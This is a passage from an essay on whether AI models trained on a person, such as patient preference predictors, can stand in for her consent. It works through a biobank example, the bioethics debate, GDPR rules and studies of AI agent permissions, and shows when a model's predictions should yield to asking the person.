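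None of these experiments used a model of the participant. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who had a real decision to make, such as whether to take a job in another city. Most of them talked for at least seven minutes with an avatar that had their own face, aged by 30 years, and a copy of their voice. The avatar ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described how well their life had gone after they chose a particular option. A control group thought about the decision without an avatar.

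| Avatars | What the researchers counted | With avatars | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option only | Moved to the first option | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Second option only | Moved to the second option | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both options | Moved to either option | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both options and a new one | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The first two differences could fairly easily be due to chance. The last two are statistically stronger, but each group had only about 40 people, so the 20% who chose a new option were eight people, compared with one in the control group. The system generated these new options from each person's goals and values. For example, it might suggest becoming a professor of bioengineering to someone torn between medicine and engineering.

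The experiment doesn't show that the familiar face and voice made the difference, because no group talked to an avatar that looked like a stranger. The avatars also advocated a choice, whereas a personal model is supposed to predict one. But a prediction labelled "what you would say" might be at least as persuasive. In Strandberg and colleagues' work on choice blindness, people's political views moved toward answers they mistakenly believed were their own. None of the experiments covered here tested whether false answers from a model trained on the person have the same effect.

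A simple calculation shows what feedback does to the model. In the earlier example of shrinkage, a keen donor rates her willingness to share samples at 0.9 on average, while similar donors average 0.5. After four ratings, the model estimates 0.66. Suppose that from then on she accepts the model's estimate each time and the system stores it as her own rating. After m such ratings, the new estimate is:

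(4 × 0.9 + m × 0.66 + 6 × 0.5) / (4 + m + 6) = 0.66

The result is 0.66 whatever the value of m.

| Ratings in the record | Estimate if all are her own | Estimate if she accepts the model's after the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The model's error never grows, but the model stops learning while seeming to become more reliable. By the thirtieth rating, it has a long record, gives five-sixths of the weight to what looks like the donor's own average, and has matched every recent answer. Real donors would reject some of the estimates, so the model would still improve, but slowly.

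Feedback is harder to detect than the other kinds of drift because it raises the model's measured accuracy. To detect it, the biobank would have to hide the model's prediction from Ruth on some randomly chosen questions until she had answered them. If the model matched 85% of the answers she gave after seeing its prediction and 70% of the others, most of the difference would be due to its influence on her.

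### Why a familiar voice hides the errors

Ruth's family may trust a model more because it uses her favourite expressions, but models imitate style more easily than opinions. *TwinVoice* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate particular people, found that leading models of the time were good at surface style but poor at recalling facts about the person and keeping opinions stable. Newer models may do better, but sounding like Ruth will still be weak evidence that a model is right about her.

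In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) had already raised Marchegiani's worry that a fine-tuned P4 could express the base model's views in the patient's own phrases. Doctors and relatives would then hear a confident, personal answer that might be the opposite of what the patient wanted.

The term "digital twin" adds to the problem. In engineering, where the term comes from, it means a computer model that precisely mirrors a physical system. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (2026) considers three senses in which a model could be a person's twin, roughly that it behaves as she does (behaviourist), represents the world as she does (representational), or has experiences like hers (phenomenal). The paper argues that current systems meet none of these conditions, and that the label encourages misplaced trust, especially among grieving families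 and patients who may soon be unable to decide for themselves. The mega-study supports the argument on behaviour, since a twin whose answers are closer to a generic model's than to the person's doesn't mirror her precisely.

Some people who build twins make more modest claims. *Synthetic Personalities* calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of data captures a whole person, and says the goal is to be close enough to be useful. Peng and colleagues prefer the term "comparative profiles", which fits their finding that twins are better at ranking people than at giving their actual answers. A doctor would probably ask more questions about a patient's "comparative profile" than about her "twin".

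Defenders of personal models can reply that relatives are no more transparent. A husband may assume that his wife wants what he would want, or describe her as she was when they married 40 years ago. Relatives predict treatment choices correctly only about two-thirds of the time, and they too can sound convincing because they know how the patient talks. Starke and Jox accept that surrogates are often wrong and that critics should avoid double standards. But they point out that nobody would rely on a relative whose view on life support changed with the wording of the question, and they cite evidence that language models can be inconsistent in this way.

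The reply is a good argument against rejecting personal models just because they make mistakes. However, a relative's mistakes usually affect one patient, and different families will often err in different directions. Personal models that share a base model can share its biases. If that base model underestimates how intrusive people find commercial use of their data, a biobank with 10,000 donors could get thousands of predictions that lean toward consent, each in a different donor's style. Staff who read them one at a time would have no reason to suspect a common cause.

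## Whether a predicted answer can stand in for consent

Even without this shared bias, a biobank would still have to decide what it may do with a correct prediction. Suppose Ruth's model correctly predicts that she would say yes to the drug company. The biobank then has accurate information about her, but she hasn't agreed to anything. Doctors act on such predictions whenever they follow a substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would decide if she could from the moral claim that others should then decide the same way. Tests of a model's accuracy are evidence only about the factual question.

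The argument for relying on a model needs both parts:

1. Respecting a person means deciding in line with her values.
2. A personal model identifies those values better than the alternatives.
3. Nobody can practicably ask her.
4. So the model's prediction should guide the decision.

Earp and colleagues defend roughly this argument for patients, and in their 2026 review they reply to every published criticism of the P4 they could find. They want the prediction to inform relatives and doctors, who would still make the decision. A biobank that treated the prediction as Ruth's consent would need a much stronger conclusion than theirs.

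### Is the model the best guide to her values?

Relatives predict patients' treatment choices correctly only about two-thirds of the time, but critics doubt that a model would be a better guide. Sharadin points out that a language model's answer can depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as how politely someone words the question. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test many wordings and combine the results, and that wording sways people too. Rzepiński and co-authors require a decision based on a patient's reconstructed personality to match her preferences with certainty, which Earp and colleagues call unrealistic because no relative could meet that standard either. This reply is convincing, but their reply to Sharadin is less so, since, as Starke and Jox noted, nobody would rely on a relative who was swayed by the wording of a question.

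Other critics distrust the data. People use social media to show the life they want others to see, so a model trained on their posts might learn that image rather than their actual values. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can use interviews and questionnaires instead. They add that people also present polished versions of themselves when they discuss future care with doctors and family, perhaps by stressing religion and playing down personal freedom.

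Researchers also disagree about how much more accurate than relatives a model has to be. The P4's designers originally thought that a small improvement would be enough. Ballantyne and Style objected that this ignores the data security, regulation, staff training and patient time that a P4 would require. Earp and colleagues now concede that the best case for a P4 depends on a large gain in accuracy. They add that even without one, a P4 could answer quickly, draw on material from the past few weeks, take some of the pressure off relatives, and help patients who have nobody to speak for them. The last benefit seems the most important, because decisions for those patients might otherwise use no personal information at all.

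The best alternative to a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) may be an advance directive, a document in which a patient sets out what care she wants if she can no longer decide. Mertes compares a directive to a "simple hammer" that does the job without a P4. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that this poor record is a reason to improve directives, and that developers should put as much effort into helping people state their wishes as into predicting them.

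### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that better technology wouldn't fix the P4's problems. In her view, its prediction must be close to what the patient would have chosen, and it must rest on the patient's own expressed beliefs and values instead of on what similar people want. The second requirement is the reason to build a P4 instead of a simpler P3. She thinks a P4 can meet both requirements only if the patient's record contains relevant evidence, and in that case people could look at the evidence directly.

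Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed, and she has left no advance directive. Suppose Alice had a long exchange with a close friend a month earlier about a right-to-die case, and wrote that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 trained on her messages predicts that she would refuse life support. The prediction is probably right, but the model is unnecessary because the message itself is better evidence. Her family can see when she wrote it, to whom, and how seriously.

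If Alice never wrote anything about medical care, religion or related values, the P4 is unhelpful. It fills the gap from its base model, so even a correct answer depends on what other people want, just as a P3's would. The P4's answer is also more misleading, because a doctor who uses a P3 at least knows that the result is a population statistic.

Marchegiani considers a third version the most realistic. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she repeated this teaching in posts and family messages. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model will probably reproduce the view that appears more often in its training data. The P4's designers suggested training more heavily on important sources, but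 this wouldn't help here because both views come from private conversations of the same period.

Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool called the Patient Preference Retriever. The software would divide a patient's messages and documents into passages and keep the date and source of each. A language model would turn the doctor's question into two opposite statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its negation. The software would use embeddings to find the passages closest to each statement. Alice's family and doctors would see two lists of her own words, with links to the originals, and weigh them themselves. One list might include an email to her sister about not wanting to live attached to machines, and the other a message about not wanting to leave her children alone.

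When there is no evidence, this tool may return nothing or a few irrelevant passages, which is safer than a confident guess. But it is worse for privacy, because a search through Alice's messages could reveal an affair or a friend's secrets to her whole family. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reader bound by confidentiality could check the results first. Mixed results might also leave a family undecided, but she thinks this is better than hiding the conflict behind a single answer.

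Retrieval involves more interpretation than it seems to. Marchegiani's sample results list Alice's organ donor registration as a sign that she may not have wanted life support, and a remark that her faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she may have. Neither passage mentions life support, so someone has to infer the connection. The search could also put passages in the wrong list, because embeddings are good at matching subjects but may not distinguish a statement from its negation, which shares its subject and most of its words.

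Still, one of Earp and colleagues' own examples supports her. To show that a P4 could give reasons, they imagine it citing a 1990 email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate, like his friend's father after a stroke. This would be a good reason, but a search could have found the same email without any risk of the model making it up.

### When the record contains a principle but no answer

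Alice's record contains a clear statement, nothing relevant, or conflicting statements. Ruth's could instead contain a principle. Suppose she once emailed her brother that researchers could have her blood if it helped sick people, but that she didn't want anyone using it to sell her things. This principle doesn't settle the drug company's request, because drug companies help sick people by selling them things.

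Marchegiani would count this email as relevant evidence, since her definition covers values that shape a decision as well as explicit choices. A search would find the email, but the biobank's staff would still have to work out what it implies for the joint project. A language model could propose an interpretation and give reasons that the staff could check against the email. This would help somewhat, but only if the email is retrieved, because otherwise nobody could check the reasons.

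Sometimes a principle exists only as a pattern in a person's choices. In the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, the record contained no explanations, yet a small network fitted to each person's choices predicted somewhat better than a language model that had learned only what the group tended to choose. The comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the personal choices contained information that couldn't be quoted from the record or inferred from the population. So Marchegiani's two options, reading the answer in the record or falling back on the population, don't cover every case.

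| What the record contains | What a search provides | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's answer to this request | The answer | Nothing |
| A principle in her own words | The principle, which staff must apply | A proposed application that staff can check |
| Only a pattern in her choices | A list of choices | An estimate of the pattern |
| Nothing relevant | Nothing, or stray passages | A guess based on other people |

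Marchegiani could reply that people can read the choices as evidence too, but 20 comparisons of age, dependants and drinking habits are hard to combine by eye. An experiment could settle the matter by giving relatives or an ethics committee the retrieved passages, giving a model the same record, and comparing their predictions. Nobody appears to have done this. Marchegiani accepts that this is the right comparison, but says a model's predictions would probably have to be significantly more accurate to make up for the model being harder to check.

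Ruth's model would be close to the bottom row of the table on a question as far from her record as the promise to a dying parent, even though its answer would look no different from its other answers.

### Autonomy as more than satisfied preferences

On some views, a model could predict a person's choices perfectly and still fail to respect her. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, rejects two assumptions behind the P4: that others can respect the autonomy of a patient who can no longer decide by following a prediction, and that respecting autonomy means only giving people the treatments they prefer. For Annoni, autonomy is something a person exercises by deciding.

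He supports this with a case about a placebo, which *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs. If acting on a patient's presumed values were enough to respect her autonomy, it would be enough even for patients who can still decide. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it. That would plainly wrong her, so acting on her presumed values can't be enough to respect her autonomy.

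Earp and colleagues reply that a competent patient's current choice has priority, and deceiving her bypasses it. An unconscious patient has no current choice to bypass, so doctors should turn to the next best guides, first any instructions she left and then her more general values. They describe respect for autonomy as a spectrum. They also argue that Annoni's standard, which requires explicit, actual and specific consent from the person herself, would rule out practices that bioethicists generally accept. Advance directives can't foresee every situation, unconscious patients in emergencies don't consent at all, and donors who give broad consent don't know which studies will follow.

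According to Marchegiani, Annoni objected that a preference has to have been "directly expressed by the patient through some specific act of self-determination". Emails and posts reveal a patient's attitudes, but the patient wasn't deciding about treatment by writing them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* makes a similar point, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is an act and not just evidence of what someone would choose. Similarly, a woman can leave her house to her niece through a will, but not through affectionate letters, even if they prove she would have wanted the niece to have it.

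The comparison with broad consent is weaker because a donor who gives broad consent signs a form that permits later studies, while a prediction drawn from her emails involves no such act. Emergency treatment is a better example for Earp and colleagues, since the patient has done nothing to give consent. But doctors can justify treating her by the harm that waiting would cause, without claiming that she consented.

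Starke and Jox object that a prediction could be right by luck, whereas respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying her own reasons, which usually takes a relationship with her. They add that only another autonomous agent, with consciousness and free will, can fully respect a person's autonomy. Earp and colleagues reply in their review that others often don't need to know a person's reasons. For example, if a grandfather wants doctors to withhold treatment when his chance of recovering his faculties is below 25%, his family can respect that wish without knowing why he chose it.

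A correct prediction by software probably doesn't always serve a patient's autonomy worse than a stranger's wrong guess about her wishes. But Starke and Jox also have a practical worry, which doesn't depend on their view of persons. They expect that once a model has proved more accurate than relatives, relatives will no longer dare to overrule it, or hospitals won't let them. Its predictions would then settle decisions in practice, whatever the official procedure. Earp and colleagues would keep use of the P4 optional and begin with small trials that measure whether families feel pressure to defer to it. One of their reviewers still compared it to Pandora's box, because its influence might spread and be hard to measure.

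In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, a summary of his argument for a general audience, Annoni (2024) suggests that a P4 could honour a patient's unique identity and ease the burden on relatives. He counts these as separate goods from autonomy, and he doesn't rule out building one. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* discusses a related suggestion by Brudney, who asks why anyone should care what a patient would choose when she can't exercise agency at all. He answers that what matters is authenticity, meaning a life that remains recognisably hers, and that this is part of what is good for her.

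Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what "autonomy" means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty (forming and expressing one's own decision) from autonomy as authenticity (receiving treatment that fits one's preferences). A prediction can support authenticity if it is accurate, but neither a prediction nor a relative's decision supports sovereignty.

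### Actual, delegated and hypothetical consent

Consent can mean at least three things in Ruth's case. If she reads about the joint project and agrees to it, she gives actual consent. If she authorises her sister, a committee or a piece of software to decide for her, her consent is delegated. If she has done neither but would agree if asked, her consent is only hypothetical. A personal model's prediction is evidence of hypothetical consent, however accurate the model is.

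John Rawls justified principles of justice by asking what people would agree to in an imaginary situation. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) adapts this objection, saying that hypothetical consent is "no consent at all" rather than a weak form of consent. Consenting is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone uses it.

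Enoch also considers the objection that hypothetical consent doesn't matter in itself. Suppose an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live. Her wish to live seems to be a good enough reason to treat her, so her hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch replies that she might have agreed for many reasons, such as fear of death, duty to her family or the hope of finishing a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent matters in itself.

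Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse the transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion, in his example, forbids it. The other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the second patient, but that treating the first is at least more troubling. She endorses her refusal and sees it as part of who she is, while the second patient may see his fear as a nuisance he wishes he could get rid of. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can matter when it reflects a person's deep commitments, because ignoring those commitments amounts to an assault on the self.

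Enoch gives hypothetical consent a limited role by separating two concerns that actual consent can address. Non-alienation is the concern that a person's life should fit her deepest commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that she should have the final say. Hypothetical consent can address non-alienation but not sovereignty, and for some acts sovereignty is decisive. If someone refuses sex, no claim about what she would have agreed to in other circumstances can make it permissible.

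For Ruth, the distinction makes a predicted "no" more useful than a predicted "yes". If her model indicates that the joint project would violate something she cares about deeply, the biobank has a reason to leave her sample out, and it doesn't need her permission to do that. If the model indicates that she would be happy to help, using her sample probably wouldn't alienate her, but she still has had no say in the decision.

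Enoch's patients also show that the first premise of the argument for relying on a model is ambiguous. Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict what a patient would actually choose or what best fits her values. Earp and colleagues now favor predicting what fits her values, and say that doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs merely because a morbid fear of needles would have stopped her agreeing. The needle case is persuasive, but the general policy makes a model harder to test. If Ruth rejects a prediction, its defenders can claim that the model has identified her deeper values and that her answer was a lapse, in which case her answer would no longer count as a check on the model.

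Delegated consent avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose Ruth signs a form that lets her model approve cancer studies involving companies, and she can cancel it at any time. Her signature would then provide the permission for the joint project, and the model would only determine how to use it. Broad consent already works somewhat like this, with an ethics committee in place of the model. But a delegation covers only what she understood when she signed. If the biobank never told her that the model is wrong about one donor in four, or that it tends to predict yes too often, she accepted a different arrangement from the one she got. Permission to build a model of her also doesn't include permission to let it decide. Earp and colleagues want patients to agree in advance to the use of their data, but that agreement alone would not delegate any decisions.

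### The patient who can't answer and the donor who can

Even if we accept hypothetical consent as a guide, the argument still depends heavily on the third premise, that nobody can practicably ask the person. This is often true in hospitals, where between a quarter and a third of adult inpatients can't make their own decisions when key choices arise, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Somebody has to decide for them, and doing nothing is also a decision, because a patient who needs a ventilator will die without one. The question is then whether the model is a better guide than a relative, a doctor or chance.

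Ruth, by contrast, can answer a letter, and the biobank can wait for her reply. Leaving her sample in the freezer doesn't change her own situation. Asking loses some donors, and waiting may delay a cancer treatment for future patients. These are reasons to use her sample, but they don't show that she has agreed, because they would apply just as much if she were going to refuse.

In an example from Enoch, a woman is about to step onto a bridge she doesn't know is unstable. A bystander who doesn't share her language has no time to warn her, so he holds her back, which may be permissible because she would have wanted him to. Grabbing her would be much harder to justify if he could have told her about the danger. Similarly, a biobank with six weeks before a study starts can ask its donors, which makes relying on their predicted answers much harder to justify.

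The P4's designers would probably agree. In their reply to Annoni, Earp and colleagues write that respecting a competent person's autonomy usually means deferring to her decision, and that the P4 should not override people who can still decide. So the argument from substituted judgment doesn't support replacing Ruth's answer with a prediction. The argument is stronger for donors who have developed dementia, or whom the biobank can't trace despite a serious effort. But the biobank can usually leave their samples unused, so the case for acting on a prediction is still weaker than it is at a hospital bedside.

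### What data protection law requires

European law gives a predicted yes even less weight. Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent to the use of personal data as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, which she gives through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 9, consent to the use of health or genetic data must also be explicit. Article 7 requires the organisation to be able to show that the person consented, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

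Ruth has made no statement about the joint project and taken no action, so a prediction can't meet the GDPR's definition of consent. Recital 32, one of the recitals that explain how to read the GDPR's articles, rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. A model that fills in "yes" for a donor who hasn't replied is much like a pre-ticked box, even if the prediction is correct. The biobank also couldn't demonstrate her consent by proving that the model is accurate, because this would show only that she would probably have agreed.

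Recital 33 allows consent to be less specific for scientific research, because researchers often can't fully identify the purpose of their research when they collect data. People may consent to "certain areas of scientific research" as long as the research keeps to recognised ethical standards, and they should be able to choose only some areas or parts of projects. At enrolment, Ruth could have agreed to cancer research that involves companies, which might well have covered the joint project without any model. But the recital relaxes only how precisely she must describe what she allows, so a model still can't add an area that she never chose.

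Consent is not the only legal basis for using data. The GDPR also permits some scientific research on health and genetic data under EU or national law, with safeguards. Where such a law applies, the biobank may not need Ruth's consent under the GDPR, though rules on medical research or the biobank's own promises to donors may still require it. Where consent is not required, a prediction could have a modest use, such as identifying donors who would probably object. But the model would need its own legal basis. A record of Ruth's moral views may also reveal her political opinions or her religious or philosophical beliefs, which Article 9 protects too.

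AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf raise a similar problem when they click "I agree". Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. But whether such a click also counts as consent to the use of personal data is disputed, and the GDPR has no specific rule for adults who leave that decision to software.

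Recital 32 of the GDPR lists choosing technical settings as one way to consent, which supports treating an agent's click on a cookie banner as its user's consent. On this view, a user who tells her agent to accept cookies that measure traffic and refuse those for advertising has made a clear choice, and the agent only carries it out. The argument against is that consent must be informed. Under Recital 42, a person should at least know who will use her data and for what purposes, and the user may never have heard of the website her agent is visiting.

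An agent that predicts a user's answers is harder to defend than one that follows her instructions. The permission assistant in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* infers a user's new decisions from her earlier ones, so a particular click may not reflect any actual wish of hers. The website must be able to demonstrate consent, but it receives the same click either way. If the click was valid consent, the user can withdraw it later, but whatever the website did with her data before then remains lawful. If it wasn't valid, the website never had her consent and may have no way of finding out.

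## When the model should answer and when it should ask

Suppose Ruth signs a form that lets her model decide new research requests on her behalf. The biobank can still write to her instead of using the model's answer. The model saves her time but is sometimes wrong. Whether to use it depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, how likely the model is to be right, and how much trouble it is to ask her.

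### A rule for a person who can be reached

Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, c the cost of asking, and p the probability that the model is right. If the model answers, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If the biobank asks, the cost is c. So the model should answer only when

(1 − p) × L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L

If an error is twenty times as bad as an interruption, c/L is 0.05 and p must exceed 0.95. If an error is twice as bad, p must exceed 0.5.

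The model may need to be more confident to approve a request than to refuse one, because a wrong "yes" sends Ruth's sample to a company she objects to, while a wrong "no" leaves it in the freezer. If a wrong "yes" is as bad as sending her twenty letters to ask, and a wrong "no" is as bad as sending her two, the model has to be 95% sure before it approves a request but only 50% sure before it refuses one.

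The rule assumes that asking always gives the right answer. But Ruth may answer wrongly, perhaps because she is in a hurry. If she does so with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + qL, and the threshold falls to 1 − q − c/L. With q at 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

People do approve things hastily. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated AI agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the system showed them.

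These aren't error rates, because some people may have welcomed the extra actions. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the group that decided on all 18 actions spent only about eight seconds on each. A letter about a research project would take Ruth longer, but she might still tick "yes" without much thought.

### Why average accuracy isn't enough

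The rule depends on p, the probability that the model is right about this kind of question. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 test questions correctly. It gets 72 of the 75 questions close to the person's record right, but only 13 of the 25 distant ones. So p is 0.96 for close questions and 0.52 for distant ones.

If the threshold is 0.95, a model that goes by the average of 0.85 will ask the person all 100 questions, although it could have answered 75 of them. If the threshold is 0.8, it will answer all 100 and get 12 of the 25 distant questions wrong.

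The model could state its confidence in each answer, but a stated 95% is useful only if about 95% of those answers are right. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In its tests, 12 language models were given three facts about each of 150 invented people, then asked to do tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model, which agreed closely with a human on a sample of 400 claims, judged that 35% to 49% of the claims about the person went beyond the evidence, depending on the model tested. The share was 27% for concrete tasks such as the gift and 59% for imaginative ones such as the apartment.

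The 12 models also checked their own claims. The models that flagged the fewest claims tended to have the most unsupported ones, although 12 models are too few to establish a pattern. Within a single model, the self-check was moderately good at ranking claims by how well they were supported. A biobank could therefore use stated confidence to decide which questions to send to Ruth first. Before treating a stated 95% as p, it would have to compare answers given with that confidence to donors' own answers.

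### Predicting permissions for AI agents

The closest working case of predicted consent is the assistant in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, which predicts what data a user would let an AI agent share. The researchers recruited 205 Americans online to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant saw 20 requests in areas such as travel, health and finance, and decided whether the agent could share the data. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for that occasion and ask to be asked again next time. In a quarter of the requests, the agent asked for some data it didn't need.

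The researchers built a model of each participant from four-fifths of the requests and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested on every request. The models predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Always predicting approval would have been correct about 69% of the time, since 5,244 of the participants' 7,563 decisions were approvals. With no earlier decisions from a participant, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting approval. With one to four earlier decisions, it scored 77.7%.

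When the researchers counted only predictions with a stated confidence of at least 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4%. But these predictions covered only 25.9% of decisions, which implies the model was right about 82% of the time on the others. The table applies the rule to these results and shows the total penalty for 100 decisions, counting one interruption as 1 and assuming people answer correctly when asked.

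| Cost of an error | Always ask | Model answers only when confident | Model always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 interruptions | 100 | 81 | 75 |
| 10 interruptions | 100 | 89 | 149 |
| 20 interruptions | 100 | 103 | 298 |

When errors do little harm compared with interrupting the person to ask, the model should answer every question. If one error is as bad as ten interruptions, it should answer when confident and ask otherwise. If one error is as bad as twenty, the model should ask every time, because even its confident answers fall just short of the required 95% accuracy.

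The remaining errors varied widely by user and by type of data. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. It was 49% for one user, who usually shared data about travel, health and the home but refused to share data about shopping, finance and social life. The researchers suspect that the model applied the pattern from one group of domains to the other. The model also tended to follow recommendations based on similar users even when those recommendations were wrong. By type of data, accuracy ranged from 100% for fitness goals to 59% for payment details, where the model refused most of the sharing that users would have allowed.

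The test also left out the hardest decisions, those where participants wanted the agent to ask them again. The researchers tested the model only on decisions that participants had answered with "always" or "never", which on average were less than half of their answers. The 85.1% therefore applies only to decisions that people were willing to settle in advance, and the study doesn't show how well the model can recognise the ones they want to make themselves.

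### Having the person check the principles

Commercial AI agents mostly offer a choice between constant permission requests and automated review that users can't always control, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Several safeguards could give Ruth a middle option by making the model more accurate, measuring its accuracy better or reducing the harm from its mistakes.

The biobank could start by listing the principles the model has inferred and asking Ruth to approve or correct them. This can catch answers that come from the base model's general training and principles that the model applies too strictly. If the list includes "no commercial users", Ruth can add an exception for her nephew's disease. A short list might take her ten minutes to review.

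In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer review with 20 employees of one organisation. Software read 90 days of each person's work messages and meeting transcripts, then rated how well 92 statements about communication style described that person, with quotations as evidence. The employees had already rated themselves. In 411 reviews of related groups of ratings, they accepted the software's assessment 141 times, rejected it 142 times, chose a compromise 42 times and gave up their own rating for the software's 31 times. The other 55 reviews had no clear outcome.

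The employees caught many errors. For example, their profiles tended to rate them as far more precise communicators than they thought they were. Some employees also learned about themselves. One had said they rarely made people laugh, but the transcripts showed otherwise. But each session took two hours, about half an hour for setup and self-rating and the rest for reviewing the profile and sample messages. It is also harder to check someone's moral principles against a transcript than to check whether they make people laugh.

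Endorsement is weaker evidence if the person sees the model's answer before giving her own. Participants who tested the resuscitation prototype built by Sim and colleagues recorded their own choices first. They agreed with 65 of its 75 recommendations (87%), but in nine of those cases they had originally chosen the opposite, so the prototype had matched only 56 of their original choices (75%). The nine changes may have been improvements, but they don't show that the prototype correctly predicted what people wanted.

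People can also be convinced by a model that is only moderately accurate. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a chatbot for a month and then examined the values that an AI had inferred from their messages. The AI predicted their answers to a values questionnaire with moderate accuracy, overestimating independence and underestimating tradition, but 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. The biobank should therefore record Ruth's answers to a few cases before it shows her the list of principles. This adds a few minutes and helps to catch any shift in her views that comes from adopting the model's mistakes.

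### Asking better questions and showing the sources

When the biobank has to ask Ruth, it should save her time by picking a case on which the rival principles disagree, such as a drug company's own cancer trial. Her answer can reveal that the model has settled on the wrong principle or missed an exception. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of rules that fit her record, so separating the 32 rules that fit her answers when requests have three features would take at least five questions, and more if she sometimes changes her mind. The first few questions are probably the most useful. In the permissions study, decisions on one to four requests added about 11 percentage points of accuracy, and all later decisions together added about seven.

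The biobank could also show Ruth which of her statements the model used for an answer. This would help her catch answers that come from the base model's general training, because they may have no relevant statement behind them. Checking would take her perhaps a minute per answer. Marchegiani would show her the statements without an answer, which also avoids influencing her.

The display should make missing evidence obvious. When the software tested by Shang and colleagues found no examples of a trait such as anger, it gave a low rating by default. The employees often agreed with that rating, since most of them didn't lose their temper at work. Silence would be a poor basis for rating Ruth, who may take promises seriously even though she has never mentioned them in a biobank form.

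Developers should also store the model's inferences separately from her statements. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, most models steadily added guesses to their notes about a user, and those that added the most almost never removed one. The prompt told them to keep earlier entries, which probably made this worse. A stored guess could later appear as the source for another guess.

### Testing on another domain

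None of these checks measures p. Measuring it requires testing the model on answers withheld from it. If the biobank wants to use the model in a new domain, it should withhold all the answers in one domain at a time. The permissions study split its data by request, so a model tested on a finance request could have seen the same person's other finance decisions. Withholding all the finance decisions would have shown how well the model handles a domain where it has seen no answers. Such a test catches principles that the model extends too far and defaults that happen to work in familiar domains.

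Ruth would have to answer about 59 questions in the new domain, and the model would have to predict every answer correctly, before the biobank had good evidence that p exceeds 0.95. This is because a model that is right 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 59 questions in a row right. At a minute per question, the test would take Ruth about an hour, and she might have been able to answer the questions that matter in that time.

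The biobank could instead ask 600 donors one or two questions each. This takes very little effort from each donor, but it measures p for donors in general and could hide a group for whom the model works poorly, such as people with unusual combinations of opinions.

On some moral questions, no model could reach 95% accuracy. In the dilemmas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used, an average of 14% of people switched sides within about a week. If the switches were random, even a model that always predicted each person's more usual answer would be right at most about 92% of the time. If one error is as bad as twenty interruptions, the rule would generally require the model to ask about such dilemmas.

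### Answers approved in advance

A patient who may be unable to decide when a question arises can check a model's predictions beforehand. Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with the idea that a P4 could fill in a draft advance directive, which the person would then edit or approve, with her family's help if she wants it. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, propose a P4-assisted living will. While she can still decide, the person formally agrees to the use of a P4 and later confirms that her living will fits her values. Doctors could then get guidance from a system she has endorsed. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya oppose handing decisions over to a P4 completely and without checks.

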